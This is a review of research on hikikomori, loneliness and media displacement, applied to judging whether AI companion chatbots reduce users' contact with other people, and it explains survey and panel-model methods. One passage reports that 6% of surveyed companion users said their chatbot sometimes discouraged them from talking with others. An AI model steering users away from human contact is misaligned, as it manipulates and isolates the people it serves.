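# Lessons from social withdrawal research for companion AI design

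## Why study withdrawal and older media to understand AI companions?

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. They run on large language models, programs that learn to produce fluent replies by training on huge amounts of text. Much of the argument about them is over how time spent with an AI companion affects a person's contact with other people. An hour with one might replace time with friends, or it might replace television or sleep, and some users may be more willing to call someone afterwards.

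Research on today's AI companions goes back only a few years, but psychiatrists, psychologists and communication scholars have spent decades studying related cases, such as people who shut themselves in at home and viewers who grow attached to television characters. These researchers also had difficulty telling cause from effect, and they have had longer to work on it.

### Dedicated apps and general assistants

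Some companies design chatbots as companions. On Character.AI, users can choose characters made by other users, including romantic partners, fictional heroes and therapists, or create their own by setting a name, a personality and rules of behaviour. People can also talk about their personal lives with ChatGPT and other general assistants without choosing a character, as when someone who opens one to fix a spreadsheet goes on to talk about a divorce.

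Lawmakers have tried to define companions by what the software does. California's definition, restated in a California Senate Judiciary Committee bill analysis, covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. New York's definition, on the New York State Senate's website, is more specific. It covers systems that keep information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted emotional questions and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes customer-service bots.

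Actual use does not follow these lines very well. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in the United States, surveyed adults who had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. In the previous six months, 83% of them had used ChatGPT for some purpose, and only 8% had used Character.AI. Even on Character.AI, people's stated purpose is a poor guide to how they see their chatbot. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use the platform. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% used terms like "friend" or "romantic partner" when they described their chatbot in their own words. The term "AI companion" therefore has to cover use as well as design, since one person can use an assistant as a companion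 while another uses it as a calculator.

It is hard to say how common AI companions are because the answer depends heavily on the question. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* puts users at 27% of American adults who use the internet. YouGov interviewed 4,268 people to find them. But the researchers counted anyone who had used a chatbot for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement, which 66% of the group reported. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of adult internet users. Wording matters even within the one questionnaire, where 38% of the same group agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone", nearly double the share who had listed loneliness among their uses.

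Teenagers report far more use. *A third of teens prefer AI 'companions' to people, survey shows* (The Star, 2025) describes a Common Sense Media survey which found that more than seven in ten teenagers in the United States had tried AI companions by 2025 and over half used them regularly. The Collective Intelligence Project asked a broader question of about 1,058 people in 70 countries and found that 42.8% used AI for emotional support or personal issues at least once a week. These figures measure slightly different things, and a headline share is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts people who spent a single evening joking with ChatGPT.

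### Gallup's survey of young people

The most useful recent survey, by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, asked young people about human friends as well as AI. It covered 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of them had used AI as a companion. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports a similar result from the youth organisation Young Life, which found that more than a third of young people in 11 countries said they had an AI companion.

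About 93% of Gallup's respondents had a close friend whom they saw in person, so most companion users in this age group probably have someone besides AI. Even if every young person without such a friend used AI for company, they would account for only about 7 of the 33 percentage points, and nearly four in five companion users would still have a close friend they see in person. This estimate is rough because the 93% is a median across countries, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

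Companion users did report more loneliness than other young people. Gallup's researchers, whose work the Pinterest Impact Fund supported, wrote that their findings could not show whether lonely people turn to AI, AI changes people's social lives, or something else explains the link. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026), a staff report on Fingerlakes1.com, notes that 14 of the 16 countries had non-probability online samples, made up of volunteers rather than people drawn at random from the population. The percentages could therefore be some way off for any one country, and a larger sample of the same kind would not fix that.

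### Lonely people and isolated people

Loneliness is the felt gap between the relationships a person has and the ones they want. Social isolation means having few relationships or little contact, however the person feels about it. Either can occur without the other. A student who eats with four flatmates every night but could not tell any of them about a panic attack may be very lonely without being isolated. A retired man who lives alone, talks to his sister once a month and wants no more company than that is isolated but not lonely.

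Many young people in the Gallup data are in something like the student's position. The researchers measured "digital attachment" by time on a favourite platform, night-time use in bed and how often someone felt lost without a phone. *Исследование* (2026), an account in the Russian newspaper Век, reports that 42% of those with very high attachment reported marked loneliness, against 20% of those with low attachment. Even 20% is well above the share who had no close in-person friend, which was about 7%. Only 4% of the whole sample had close digital relationships and no friend they met in person.

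The distinction matters for AI companions because the two could move in opposite directions. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night might feel less lonely and therefore stop answering invitations. A researcher who measured only loneliness would record an improvement, while one who counted only hours with friends would record harm.

### Four explanations for one correlation

Suppose a survey finds, as Gallup's did, that people who use AI for company are lonelier. At least four accounts fit.

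The first is displacement, in which use of the technology reduces contact with other people. Someone spends an hour with a chatbot that they used to spend on the phone with a friend, the friendship weakens, and they become lonely, even if no one intends it. In the Elon survey, only 6% of companion users said their chatbot at times discouraged them from talking with other people. That is reassuring about one kind of manipulation but is weak evidence about displacement, because time with a chatbot can replace time with friends whatever the chatbot says.

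Stimulation is the opposite claim, that use increases or deepens human contact. A shy person might rehearse an invitation with a chatbot and then send it. This claim can fit a correlation between use and loneliness if lonelier people are more likely to use companions. For example, companions might attract people who score 8 out of 10 on a loneliness scale and lower their scores to 6, while people who never use one score 3. A survey taken at the end would still find that users are lonelier, even though every user had become less lonely.

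According to the compensation account, people turn to the technology because their social needs are already unmet. One respondent in the Elon survey wrote, "I live a very isolated life due to my health conditions", and described relying on AI for social needs. This person's isolation came before the AI use. Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main use, which fits this account. But they measured both in the same survey, and the same pattern would also appear if companion use had shrunk the networks.

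Finally, a third factor may cause both the use and the withdrawal. Trouble at home is an obvious candidate. In the Gallup survey, young people who had comfortable household finances, always felt safe at home and got on well with a caregiver rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those in the opposite circumstances. Dreading going home might make a teenager lonely and also lead them to spend the night talking to a chatbot, in which case taking the chatbot away would not fix the trouble at home.

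A single survey cannot show which of these explanations is correct. The table lists the further evidence researchers would need. The last column describes a hypothetical experiment in which researchers randomly choose who receives a companion, so that the two groups start out alike.

| Account | Why users are lonelier | What happens over time | What happens in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Use takes time from people | Contact falls after use rises | The companion group sees people less |
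| Stimulation | Lonely people start using it and improve, but not enough to catch up | Contact rises after use rises | The companion group sees people more |
| Compensation | Unmet social needs lead to use | Use rises after contact falls or loneliness grows | Contact stays about the same |
| Common cause | Another problem leads to both | Use and loneliness both rise after the other problem appears | Contact stays about the same |

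Researchers cannot use the experiment to distinguish compensation from a common cause, because under both explanations the companion itself does not affect users' contact with other people. They would have to change something else. If they gave lonely users more human company and companion use fell, compensation would look likely. If use fell only after the family's money troubles or the user's depression eased, that would point to a common cause.

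Following people over time costs less than running an experiment and is already useful. In *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem*, Hales describes a study that followed 653 teenagers for three years and found no association between early social media use and less time with friends later. If social media were replacing time with friends on a large scale, a drop in those hours should have shown up among heavier early users. This result proves nothing about chatbots, but chatbot studies can adopt the same important design choice of measuring time with friends at a later point.

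The accounts can also both be true of the same person, which a debate over which one is correct can overlook. Someone may start using a companion because a friendship has ended (compensation), then let two other friendships lapse because the companion now fills their evenings (displacement).

### Comparing different people and following the same one

This research uses two kinds of comparison, which can give opposite answers from the same data. Suppose Mia usually spends 10 minutes a day with an AI companion and 12 hours a week with friends, while Tom usually spends an hour a day with a companion and 4 hours a week with friends. In a between-person comparison, which compares Tom with Mia, more use goes with less human contact.

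Suppose a study followed both of them for several months. After weeks in which Tom's use climbs to 90 minutes a day, he sees friends for 5 hours instead of his usual 4. After weeks in which Mia's use climbs to 30 minutes, she sees hers for 13 hours instead of 12. This within-person comparison measures each person against their own usual level. Here extra use comes before extra contact, although Tom still sees far less of his friends than Mia sees of hers. These numbers are invented, and Tom could equally have dropped to 3 hours and Mia to 11. A survey of both in an ordinary week would give the same results in either case.

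To learn what an hour with a companion does, we need to know what changes for Tom when he talks to the chatbot more. This is a within-person question, so his differences from Mia are mostly a distraction. Comparing Tom with himself over time removes the influence of everything about him that stays the same, such as his temperament, his family and the town he lives in, but not of things that change. If his girlfriend leaves him in March, he may use the chatbot more that month and his social life may shrink the next, and the chatbot will appear to have caused a decline that was due to the break-up. Only an experiment deals with this problem properly, and experiments with companions have so far been short compared with the years over which friendships form and fade.

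### What the older research offers

Research on hikikomori, the Japanese term for prolonged withdrawal into the home, offers evidence on how people lose contact with others, whether heavy internet use comes before or after that loss, and what helps them return. Studies of parasocial relationships, the lasting one-sided bonds people form with media figures or fictional characters, test whether these bonds replace friendships or exist alongside them. The long dispute over television, the internet and social media is the most direct precedent, because researchers asked whether a new technology displaced human contact and had to work out how to measure that.

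The main limit of the analogy is that a chatbot answers its user, keeps details of past conversations and adapts to the user, and no earlier medium did all three. A newsreader could not answer the viewer, a novel had the same words for every reader, and replies on a social network came from other people. It is unclear whether these differences make withdrawal more or less likely. A companion that replies at three in the morning and can bring up last week's argument with a brother may satisfy more of the wish for company than a television character could, and leave the user less reason to go out. It could also suggest ringing the brother at a moment when that might help, which a soap opera could not do for a particular viewer. The older studies are therefore a better guide to who takes up a companion, and to how researchers can reach wrong conclusions about the consequences, than to how large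 those consequences will be.

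## What is hikikomori, and when does being alone count as harm?

Hikikomori can mean prolonged withdrawal into the home or a person who lives this way. Psychiatrists have redefined it several times since 1998. Much of their disagreement is about when staying at home becomes a problem. The same difficulty arises in judging whether someone who spends most evenings with an AI companion has been harmed.

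### From Saito's book to the 2020 criteria

Long-term school refusal had worried people in Japan since the 1970s, but the wider condition, hikikomori, became known through a bestselling 1998 book by the psychiatrist Tamaki Saito. *Shifting the paradigm of social withdrawal* (Kato, Sartorius and Shinfuku, 2024) traces the definitions that followed. Saito defined hikikomori as staying at home and taking no part in society for at least six months, beginning by the late twenties, with another mental disorder unlikely to be the main cause.

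Japan's health ministry issued a definition of hikikomori in 2003. According to Discover magazine, it covered people who mainly stayed at home, could not or did not take part in social activities, had been isolated for at least six months, and had no diagnosis of psychosis and no close friends. Someone who never left home but had one close friend would not have counted. In 2010 the ministry dropped the rule about friends. It also began to count people who went out but avoided everyone they met, and accepted that some might have undiagnosed schizophrenia.

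None of these definitions made suffering a separate requirement. Psychiatrists who wanted hikikomori to fit the American diagnostic manual, the DSM, added it. In 2010 Teo and Gaw proposed criteria that excluded people with depression, social phobia and some other disorders. Teo and Kato later included those people but required significant distress or impairment. Kato, Kanba and Teo kept that requirement in their 2020 criteria, which researchers now use widely.

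| Version | Withdrawal | Duration | Other mental disorders | Distress or lost functioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saito, 1998 | Stays at home, takes no part in society | 6 months or more | Unlikely to be the main cause | Not a separate requirement |
| Ministry, 2003 | Mainly at home, no social activities, no close friends | 6 months or more | No diagnosed psychosis | Not listed |
| Ministry, 2010 | Avoids school, work and other contact outside the home, but may go out | Over 6 months | Allowed | Not listed |
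| Kato, Kanba and Teo, 2020 | Marked isolation in the home | At least 6 months | Allowed | Required |

The 2020 criteria also grade severity by how often a person goes out. Cases are mild at two or three days a week, moderate at one day or less, and severe when the person rarely leaves a single room. Anyone who goes out four or more days a week is not hikikomori. In 2024 Kato and colleagues added that brief trips do not count, so a man who walks to the convenience store every night may still qualify. People who have been isolated for three to six months are "pre-hikikomori".

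A person can meet all three criteria for hikikomori without feeling lonely, though clinicians can record loneliness as an extra detail, along with lack of face-to-face contact. Amendola, Cerutti and von Wyl (2023), in *Estimating the prevalence and characteristics of people in severe social isolation*, note that the new definition is broader than earlier ones. Some earlier proposals excluded people who stayed in because of a chronic physical illness or an injury.

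Online friendships make hikikomori harder to assess. Some patients at the hikikomori clinic that Kyushu University Hospital opened in 2013 rejected the label, and one reason they gave was that they chatted with many friends through online games every day. Most of the patients who objected had significant impairment or distress. The 2020 paper recommends that clinicians assess online contact as well as direct contact, but *International experience of hikikomori (prolonged social withdrawal)* (Tan, Lee and Kato, 2021) notes that the criteria do not specify how disconnected from other people someone has to be.

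### Why the prevalence figures do not compare

The best-known figure for Japan, 1.2%, comes from Koyama, Miyake and colleagues (2010), in *Lifetime prevalence, psychiatric comorbidity and demographic correlates of "hikikomori"*. Interviewers surveyed 4,134 people in their homes and asked the 1,660 who were aged 20 to 49 whether they had ever withdrawn completely from society for six months or longer. Suwa and Suzuki (2013) report that 19 people said yes. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.8%. Koyama suspected the true rate was higher, because taking part was voluntary, and people who avoid others seem unlikely to agree to an interview.

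Wong, Li and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,010 people aged 12 to 29 by telephone for *The prevalence and correlates of severe social withdrawal (hikikomori) in Hong Kong* and found a prevalence of 1.9%. This is again about 19 people, and the plausible range is roughly 1.2% to 2.9%, so the two surveys do not establish that withdrawal is more common in Hong Kong.

Japan's latest national estimate, from a 2022 Cabinet Office survey, is that 1.46 million people are hikikomori, or 2.05% of those aged 15 to 39 and 2.02% of those aged 40 to 64. Kanagawa Prefecture's breakdown of that total puts women at 45% of the younger group and 52% of the older one. These figures do not fit the common picture of hikikomori as a problem of young men.

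These figures are not comparable enough to show that hikikomori has spread. Koyama and colleagues counted anyone who had ever withdrawn, while the Cabinet Office counted people withdrawn at the time. The surveys also covered different age groups and defined withdrawal differently. The Cabinet Office classified people by how far they usually went from home, from those who go out only to places such as a nearby convenience store to those who rarely leave their room. Since its definition did not require distress, the 1.46 million may include people who are content. Kato and colleagues suggest that the increase of about 308,000 people since the office's earlier surveys reflects the pandemic.

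Low response is another problem. For its own survey in August 2025, the city of Hiroshima sent questionnaires to 6,000 residents and got 1,859 back, or 31%. Hiroshima also counted people who had gone out only for their hobbies for at least six months. Someone with no job who left home only to fish, four days a week, could therefore be hikikomori in Hiroshima but not under the 2020 criteria.

### What the screening questionnaires measure

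Researchers often use questionnaires because interviews are slow. The most widely used is the 25-item Hikikomori Questionnaire (HQ-25), described in *On Your Own* (Muris, van der Veen and colleagues, 2025), a study of young people in the Netherlands. Respondents rate each statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), for a maximum score of 100. Eleven items concern socialising ("I stay away from other people"), eight concern isolation ("I shut myself in my room") and six concern emotional support, such as having nobody to discuss important matters with. Researchers reverse the scores for positive statements such as "I love meeting new people". The original version covers the past six months, and another from Kato's laboratory covers the past month.

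A score of 42 or more on the questionnaire indicates risk, but it is a poor way to count how many people are hikikomori. In the first validation sample of Japanese adults, this cut-off identified 94% of people with hikikomori and wrongly flagged 39% of those without it. In a town of 1,000 people where 20 are hikikomori, it would flag about 19 of them and about 380 people who are not. *Diagnostic Performance and Subcategorization of Hikikomori Cases in Oman* tests stricter cut-offs, up to 75, against a clinical interview.

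The HQ-25 also has no item about losing a job, missing school or being unable to work. A shorter form, the HiDE-S, covers those consequences. Reina (2025) explains in *Hikikomori Diagnostic Evaluation-Screening Form (HiDE-S)* that the form's 12 items come from a clinical interview that takes 5 to 20 minutes. People report how many days a week they go out briefly, how many days they go out for an hour or more, and how long this has been their pattern. They then answer seven yes-or-no questions about whether this pattern bothers them, makes them feel isolated or lonely, worries their family, has led the family to seek help, or has disrupted work, family relationships or friendships.

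### Withdrawal without distress

Those seven questions divide people who stay at home into two groups. Under Kato and colleagues' scoring rules, at least one "yes" makes the withdrawal pathological, meaning it involves distress or impairment. Someone who meets the test for physical isolation but answers "no" to all seven has non-pathological hikikomori. They proposed this second category because remote work and online classes had left many healthy people at home most of the week. A translator who works from her flat, goes out twice a week and likes it that way needs no treatment.

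The Hong Kong survey had already found people like her. Besides the 1.9% withdrawn for more than six months, Wong, Li and colleagues identified another 2.6% who were withdrawn but did not see it as a problem, and this group resembled the young people who were not withdrawn at all. The 2.5% withdrawn for less than six months looked much like the long-term cases, and withdrawal in both groups was related to problems such as self-injury. Whether people saw their withdrawal as a problem was more informative than whether it had lasted six months.

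Kato and colleagues describe a similar result from an online survey of Japanese adults without jobs. People with pathological hikikomori lasting less than three months had the strongest tendency towards gaming disorder and depression, while the non-pathological group showed less of both, however long they had been at home. The depression result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers separated the groups by whether people reported distress, which overlaps with depression. The gaming result is less circular, but it doesn't show whether gaming leads to withdrawal or follows from it.

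A single "yes" on the form can also move someone into the pathological group. The translator would have to give that answer if her mother worried that her daughter never goes out.

### Do the two groups use social media differently?

Gavin, Brosnan and Joiner (2025), in *Pathological and non-pathological hikikomori*, tested whether the two groups use social media differently. They recruited 1,420 frequent internet users aged 18 to 25 in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After excluding 185 who left home at least four days a week, they classified the other 1,235 as hikikomori, 455 of them pathological and 780 non-pathological. Gavin and colleagues stress that this figure, 87% of the sample, is not a population estimate. It mostly reflects whom they recruited and their loose criteria, which counted withdrawal of under three months and measured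 how often participants left home over only the past week.

Gavin and colleagues separated the groups with a single question about how isolated people had felt. They classified people who had felt moderately or severely isolated as pathological, and people who had felt mildly isolated or not at all as non-pathological. They relied on earlier work that had found feeling isolated to be closely related to both distress and functioning, and did not measure either directly. Their "pathological" group is therefore closer to a group of lonely people than to the group defined by the 2020 criteria. For example, a student who had stopped attending college but felt only mildly isolated would have been classified as non-pathological.

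Participants then reported their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter/X, YouTube and TikTok on an average day in the past week. For each platform, they estimated how often they had sent and received messages written for a particular person, one-click reactions such as likes, and broadcasts to a wide audience.

The two groups spent about the same amount of time on each platform. The pathological group used slightly more platforms (4.16 versus 3.84) and sent and received more messages of every kind on TikTok and YouTube. Differences were less consistent on Facebook and Instagram, and there were none on Twitter/X.

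The TikTok and YouTube effects were too small for anyone to guess a person's group from their messages. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in an outcome is associated with group membership after accounting for the other factors in the analysis, ranged from .008 to .020, or roughly 1% to 2%. Gavin and colleagues call most of their effects medium because they set the threshold for medium at .01, but the usual threshold is about .06.

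Gavin and colleagues also suggest that the pathological group mainly consumes content passively, and that this may reinforce withdrawal. Their data do not support this, because they did not measure passive viewing and the pathological group communicated more. A simpler explanation is that people who feel isolated try a little harder to reach others, though a survey taken at one moment cannot confirm that either. The more useful finding is that the groups did not differ in time spent, so recording only minutes per platform would not have distinguished lonely users from the rest.

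### Disorder, symptom or response to society?

The case for treating hikikomori as a separate condition depends on people who have no other diagnosis. The argument is that psychiatry needs a new diagnosis if no existing one explains why someone has not left the house for a year. Researchers call withdrawal without another diagnosis primary hikikomori. Koyama and colleagues found that 45.5% of those who had withdrawn had never had a mood, anxiety, impulse-control or substance-related disorder. That was only about nine of 19 people, and Tan and colleagues point out that the interviewers did not screen for personality disorders, psychosis or neurodevelopmental conditions such as autism.

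Studies that looked for the full range of disorders found very few primary cases, meaning hikikomori without another psychiatric condition. Tan and colleagues cite a Japanese study of 337 referrals and a Spanish study of 190 people, each of which found just one. This supports the view that hikikomori is usually a symptom of another condition, as when someone with social anxiety stays in to avoid being judged. Wong, Wan and colleagues (2019) write in *Hikikomori Phenomenon in East Asia* that families may prefer the word to a psychiatric diagnosis because it carries less stigma. They caution that researchers often find people through mental health services, where those with a disorder are more likely to turn up. A disorder found alongside withdrawal may also have developed after months alone.

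A third view is that people withdraw because of the society around them. *Characterizing Experiences With Hikikomori Syndrome on Twitter Among Japanese-Language Users* (Uchiyama, Bekki and colleagues, 2025) lists suspected causes in Japan, including intense pressure at school, the demand to conform and a grueling job search for young adults. Many studies also report bullying and rejection by peers. If a boy stops going to school because his classmates torment him, a diagnosis wrongly locates the problem in him. Japan's health minister expressed a similar view in a 2019 message that the ministry was still using in its 2026 training slides. He described people struggling with isolation and the difficulty of living, and called for a society that accepts them and offers safe places and a sense of having a role.

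Cases in Oman, Spain, Ukraine and elsewhere are evidence against the idea that hikikomori is peculiar to Japan. They are not evidence against social causes in general, since bullying and unemployment exist everywhere. A stronger objection to social explanations is that most people who go through the same schools and job market do not shut themselves in. Wong, Wan and colleagues also found no studies that had tested how family, school and social pressures combine to cause withdrawal.

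The symptom view fits the evidence best for people who reach a clinic, but there is much less evidence about those who never do. The views are also compatible, because bullying can bring on the social anxiety that keeps a teenager indoors. The current edition of the DSM lists hikikomori as a cultural concept of distress, which is consistent with either view. *Investigating the Overlap of Hikikomori and Autism Spectrum Disorder* notes that some researchers consider even that listing premature.

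### When someone says they are fine

Whichever view is right, being alone counts as harm only when it comes with distress or some loss of functioning, however many hours a person spends alone. The 2020 criteria accept either one because a person can have one without the other. Suppose the translator has a neighbour who also goes out twice a week. He is 22, has stopped attending lectures, sleeps through the day and no longer answers his friends. His functioning has declined, even though he might say, as she would, that he is happy with his life.

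A withdrawn person who says he is happy alone may well mean it. According to *Sensitivity and Attachment in an Italian Sample of Hikikomori Adolescents*, people who withdraw often feel better at first because they have escaped something painful, and clinical problems emerge as the withdrawal goes on. Wong, Wan and colleagues describe formerly withdrawn young people who said in hindsight that the early period had kept them from noticing their fading social skills and growing apathy, so their own accounts at the time would have been unreliable.

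Wellbeing may even be higher among people who have been withdrawn for longer. In a Hong Kong study that Wong, Wan and colleagues summarise, self-esteem and confidence were low among young people who had been withdrawn for 3 to 24 months but higher among those withdrawn for more than two years. Quality of life was also better with longer withdrawal. The researchers attribute this to the young people having found an identity in online communities. Alternatively, those who were miserable at home may have started going out again, which would leave the contented ones in the long-term group. Nonaka and colleagues (2025), in *Functioning disability and health of individuals with hikikomori*, call the quality-of-life result paradoxical because other studies report poor social participation and strained relationships among people with hikikomori.

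Muris and colleagues found that young people with more hikikomori symptoms were both lonelier and fonder of being alone. Someone like that could truthfully say that they enjoy their own company and that they are lonely. Neither answer would reveal that the 22-year-old is about to lose his place at university. The HiDE-S does cover work, friends and family, but he fills it in himself and will report the trouble only if he recognises that staying at home caused it.

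## Does time online cause withdrawal, or follow from it?

Suppose the 22-year-old who has stopped attending lectures also plays online games until five every morning. His parents may blame the games, while he may say he plays because he has nothing else left in his day. Researchers have a similar disagreement about hikikomori, and most of their evidence comes from surveys taken at a single point in time.

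Tateno, Teo and colleagues (2019) surveyed 487 college and university students in and around Sapporo for *Internet Addiction, Smartphone Addiction, and Hikikomori Trait in Japanese Young Adult*. Students who scored higher on the HQ-25 hikikomori questionnaire also tended to score higher on a test of internet addiction, which covers problems such as failing to cut down on time online. The correlation was 0.39, so one score accounts for about 15% of the variation in the other. For smartphone addiction, the correlation was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3%.

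The students' choice of online activity mattered more than their time online. The 42 who mainly played games averaged 36.3 on the HQ-25, compared with 24.7 for the 303 who mainly used social media. Students above the questionnaire's cut-off for hikikomori risk spent only about 50 minutes more online on a weekday than the rest, who averaged 4.7 hours.

None of this shows which came first, and Tateno and colleagues call it a chicken-and-egg question. They end by listing internet addiction among the risk factors for hikikomori, though their survey could not establish that it is one. The survey also included no severe cases, since every participant was well enough to fill in the form in a classroom.

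More elaborate statistics do not establish which came first. In *Hikikomori in the Middle East*, Shah, Helmy and Vally (2024) surveyed 220 people and found that loneliness statistically accounted for part of the link between problem gaming and hikikomori traits. The researchers chose to put gaming first, loneliness second and withdrawal third in their analysis, but the same correlations would appear if people withdrew, became lonely and then took up gaming.

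### Withdrawal before the internet

The history of hikikomori rules out the simplest version of the parents' view. Stip, Thibault and colleagues (2016), in *Internet Addiction, Hikikomori Syndrome, and the Prodromal Phase of Psychosis*, date the emergence of severe withdrawal in Japan to the 1970s, well before people there had the internet at home. That date fits long-term school refusal better than hikikomori as psychiatrists now define it. But even Saito's 1998 book appeared before most Japanese households were online, and it described people who had already been at home for six months or more.

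People can therefore withdraw without the internet. The internet may still make withdrawal easier to keep up, because someone who can work, shop and talk to friends from a bedroom has fewer reasons to leave it.

Stip and colleagues also describe a student in Montréal who began to withdraw after losing an academic competition. He came to spend more than 12 hours a day at his computer, mostly on games and videos. His family confiscated it for several weeks, but he remained just as isolated. He became open to change only after he had dropped out of university and run into money problems. This is only one case, and it provides little evidence about whether the computer helped start the withdrawal, since his family took it away after he was already isolated.

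More time online can be a good sign. Stip and colleagues point out that some withdrawn people use the internet to meet others with similar interests and problems. If someone who has spoken to nobody for a year joins an online game and starts talking to the other players, a survey of screen time would record only that he spends more time online.

### Compensation and displacement by gaming

The best-known account of why withdrawal might come first is Daniel Kardefelt-Winther's model of compensatory internet use. As Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Reciprocal Within-Person Dynamics Between Internet Gaming Disorder Symptoms, Physical Activity, and Loneliness*, a person goes online to feel better when something in their life goes badly, and problems develop if this becomes their usual way of coping. A boy with no friends at school might join a guild in an online game because its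 members are pleased to see him. On this account, taking the game away would leave him with no company.

Gaming can displace other activities just by taking up time, as when a boy misses so many football practices that his teammates stop asking him. Zheng, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal Association Between Internet Gaming Disorder and School Refusal Among Adolescents*, add a second mechanism, reduced motivation. Games offer clear challenges, free choice and a team to belong to, so school may come to seem dull and difficult by comparison. Gaming could then make a pupil less keen to attend even if it took up no school hours.

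### Separating a person's usual level from a temporary change

To find out whether gaming or withdrawal rises first, researchers have to survey the same people several times. They usually analyze the answers with a cross-lagged panel model, which tests whether each variable in one survey predicts the other in the next. In *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) showed that this model can produce false results when people differ in stable ways. They proposed a version with random intercepts, which are estimates of each person's usual level of gaming and withdrawal.

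Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, sets the newer model out in two steps. The first splits every score into three parts. For withdrawal (*W*) and gaming (*G*), for person *i* at wave *t*:

$$W_{it} = \mu^{W}_{t} + I^{W}_{i} + w_{it}$$

$$G_{it} = \mu^{G}_{t} + I^{G}_{i} + g_{it}$$

Here μ is the group average at that wave. *I* is how far this person usually is above or below the group average. The lowercase *w* and *g* are how far the person is from their own usual level at that wave.

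In the second step, the deviations at one wave predict the deviations at the next:

$$w_{it} = \beta_{W}\, w_{i,t-1} + \gamma_{W}\, g_{i,t-1} + d^{W}_{it}$$

$$g_{it} = \beta_{G}\, g_{i,t-1} + \gamma_{G}\, w_{i,t-1} + d^{G}_{it}$$

The β terms measure how much of a deviation carries over to the next wave, and *d* is what the model leaves unexplained. A positive γ<sub>W</sub> means that withdrawal rises after gaming rises, as displacement predicts, while a positive γ<sub>G</sub> means that gaming rises after withdrawal rises, as compensation predicts. A stable common cause would make the two *I* terms correlate, so that people who usually game more are also usually more withdrawn, but it would not appear in either γ term.

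In an invented group, people average 15 hours of gaming a week and a withdrawal score of 40. Ken usually plays for 25 hours and scores 50, which is 10 hours and 10 points above average. At the first wave he plays for 30 hours and scores 54, which is 5 hours and 4 points above his own usual levels. If β<sub>W</sub> is 0.25 and γ<sub>W</sub> is 0.4, his predicted deviation in withdrawal at the next wave is 0.25 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 3 points. His predicted score is 40 + 10 + 3 = 53, and 2 of those points come from the extra gaming.

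The ordinary model leaves out *I* and measures everyone from the group average. To see why this matters, suppose gaming has no effect on withdrawal. Ken's usual withdrawal score is 50. Aya's is 30, and she usually plays for 5 hours. At the first wave, both play their usual hours, but Ken is having a good month and Aya a bad one, so both score 40. By the second wave, Ken is back to 50 and Aya to 30.

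Both people returned to their usual levels of withdrawal, but the ordinary model only takes into account that they started out equally withdrawn. Ken played 20 hours more and ended up 20 points more withdrawn, so each hour of gaming appears to add a point. The newer model avoids this mistake because neither of them had played more than usual.

However, it needs at least three waves of data. Usami, Todo and Murayama (2019), in *Modeling reciprocal effects in medical research*, reviewed 270 medical papers that used cross-lagged models and found that 49% used only two waves. They also showed that the two models often give different results for the same data, sometimes even on whether an effect is positive or negative.

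The newer model removes the influence of stable differences between people, but *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out that it cannot remove the influence of causes that change over time, such as a break-up or the start of bullying. The waves in this research are also usually six months apart, so an effect that lasted only a week or two could go unnoticed.

### An Italian study in which withdrawal came first

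In *Emotional neglect, hikikomori behaviors and internet gaming disorder in adolescents*, Calaresi, Verrastro and Saladino (2025) surveyed 1,865 Italian pupils aged 14 to 17 who played online games for at least an hour a week. They first surveyed the pupils in May 2023, then reached 1,744 of them six months later and 1,634 (88% of the original sample) after a year. The pupils answered questions about emotional neglect in childhood, hikikomori behaviours such as staying away from other people, and symptoms of internet gaming disorder, a proposed diagnosis for gaming that causes serious distress or impairment.

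Hikikomori behaviours predicted later gaming symptoms, but not the reverse. Emotional neglect predicted both. This pattern fits the compensation hypothesis, and the study had a large sample with few dropouts.

But the researchers used a model without random intercepts, so their result could have the same flaw as the comparison of Ken and Aya. The correlations in the full article, which Giordano reprints in *Dismorfia muscolare, solitudine e comportamenti online*, suggest this is a real concern. Hikikomori scores correlated at 0.39 between the first two waves and 0.43 between the last two. If each score depended only on the one before it, the correlation across the whole year would be about 0.39 × 0.43, or 0.17. It was 0.34, as one would expect if pupils kept returning to their own stable levels. Gaming scores show the same pattern.

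The raw correlations also differed little between the two directions. Hikikomori behaviours at the first wave correlated at 0.23 with gaming symptoms at the second, while gaming symptoms at the first wave correlated at 0.16 with hikikomori behaviours at the second. Calaresi and colleagues did not measure depression, social anxiety or bullying, any of which might lead a pupil to avoid people first and spend more time on games later. Their result makes compensation more plausible, but a reanalysis with random intercepts could weaken or even reverse it.

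### The Hong Kong study

Ye, Fong and Yip (2026), in *Longitudinal Relations Between Internet Gaming Disorder Symptoms, Depressive Symptoms, and Hikikomori Symptoms*, used random intercepts. They recruited 1,560 people aged 15 to 29 in Hong Kong who played online games for at least three hours a week, mainly through university emails and social media. Participants reported their symptoms of gaming disorder, depression and hikikomori in May 2023, then again six months and a year later. Stable differences between people accounted for 53% to 62% of the variation in the three scores, so much of the variation an ordinary survey finds in this group reflects people's usual symptom levels.

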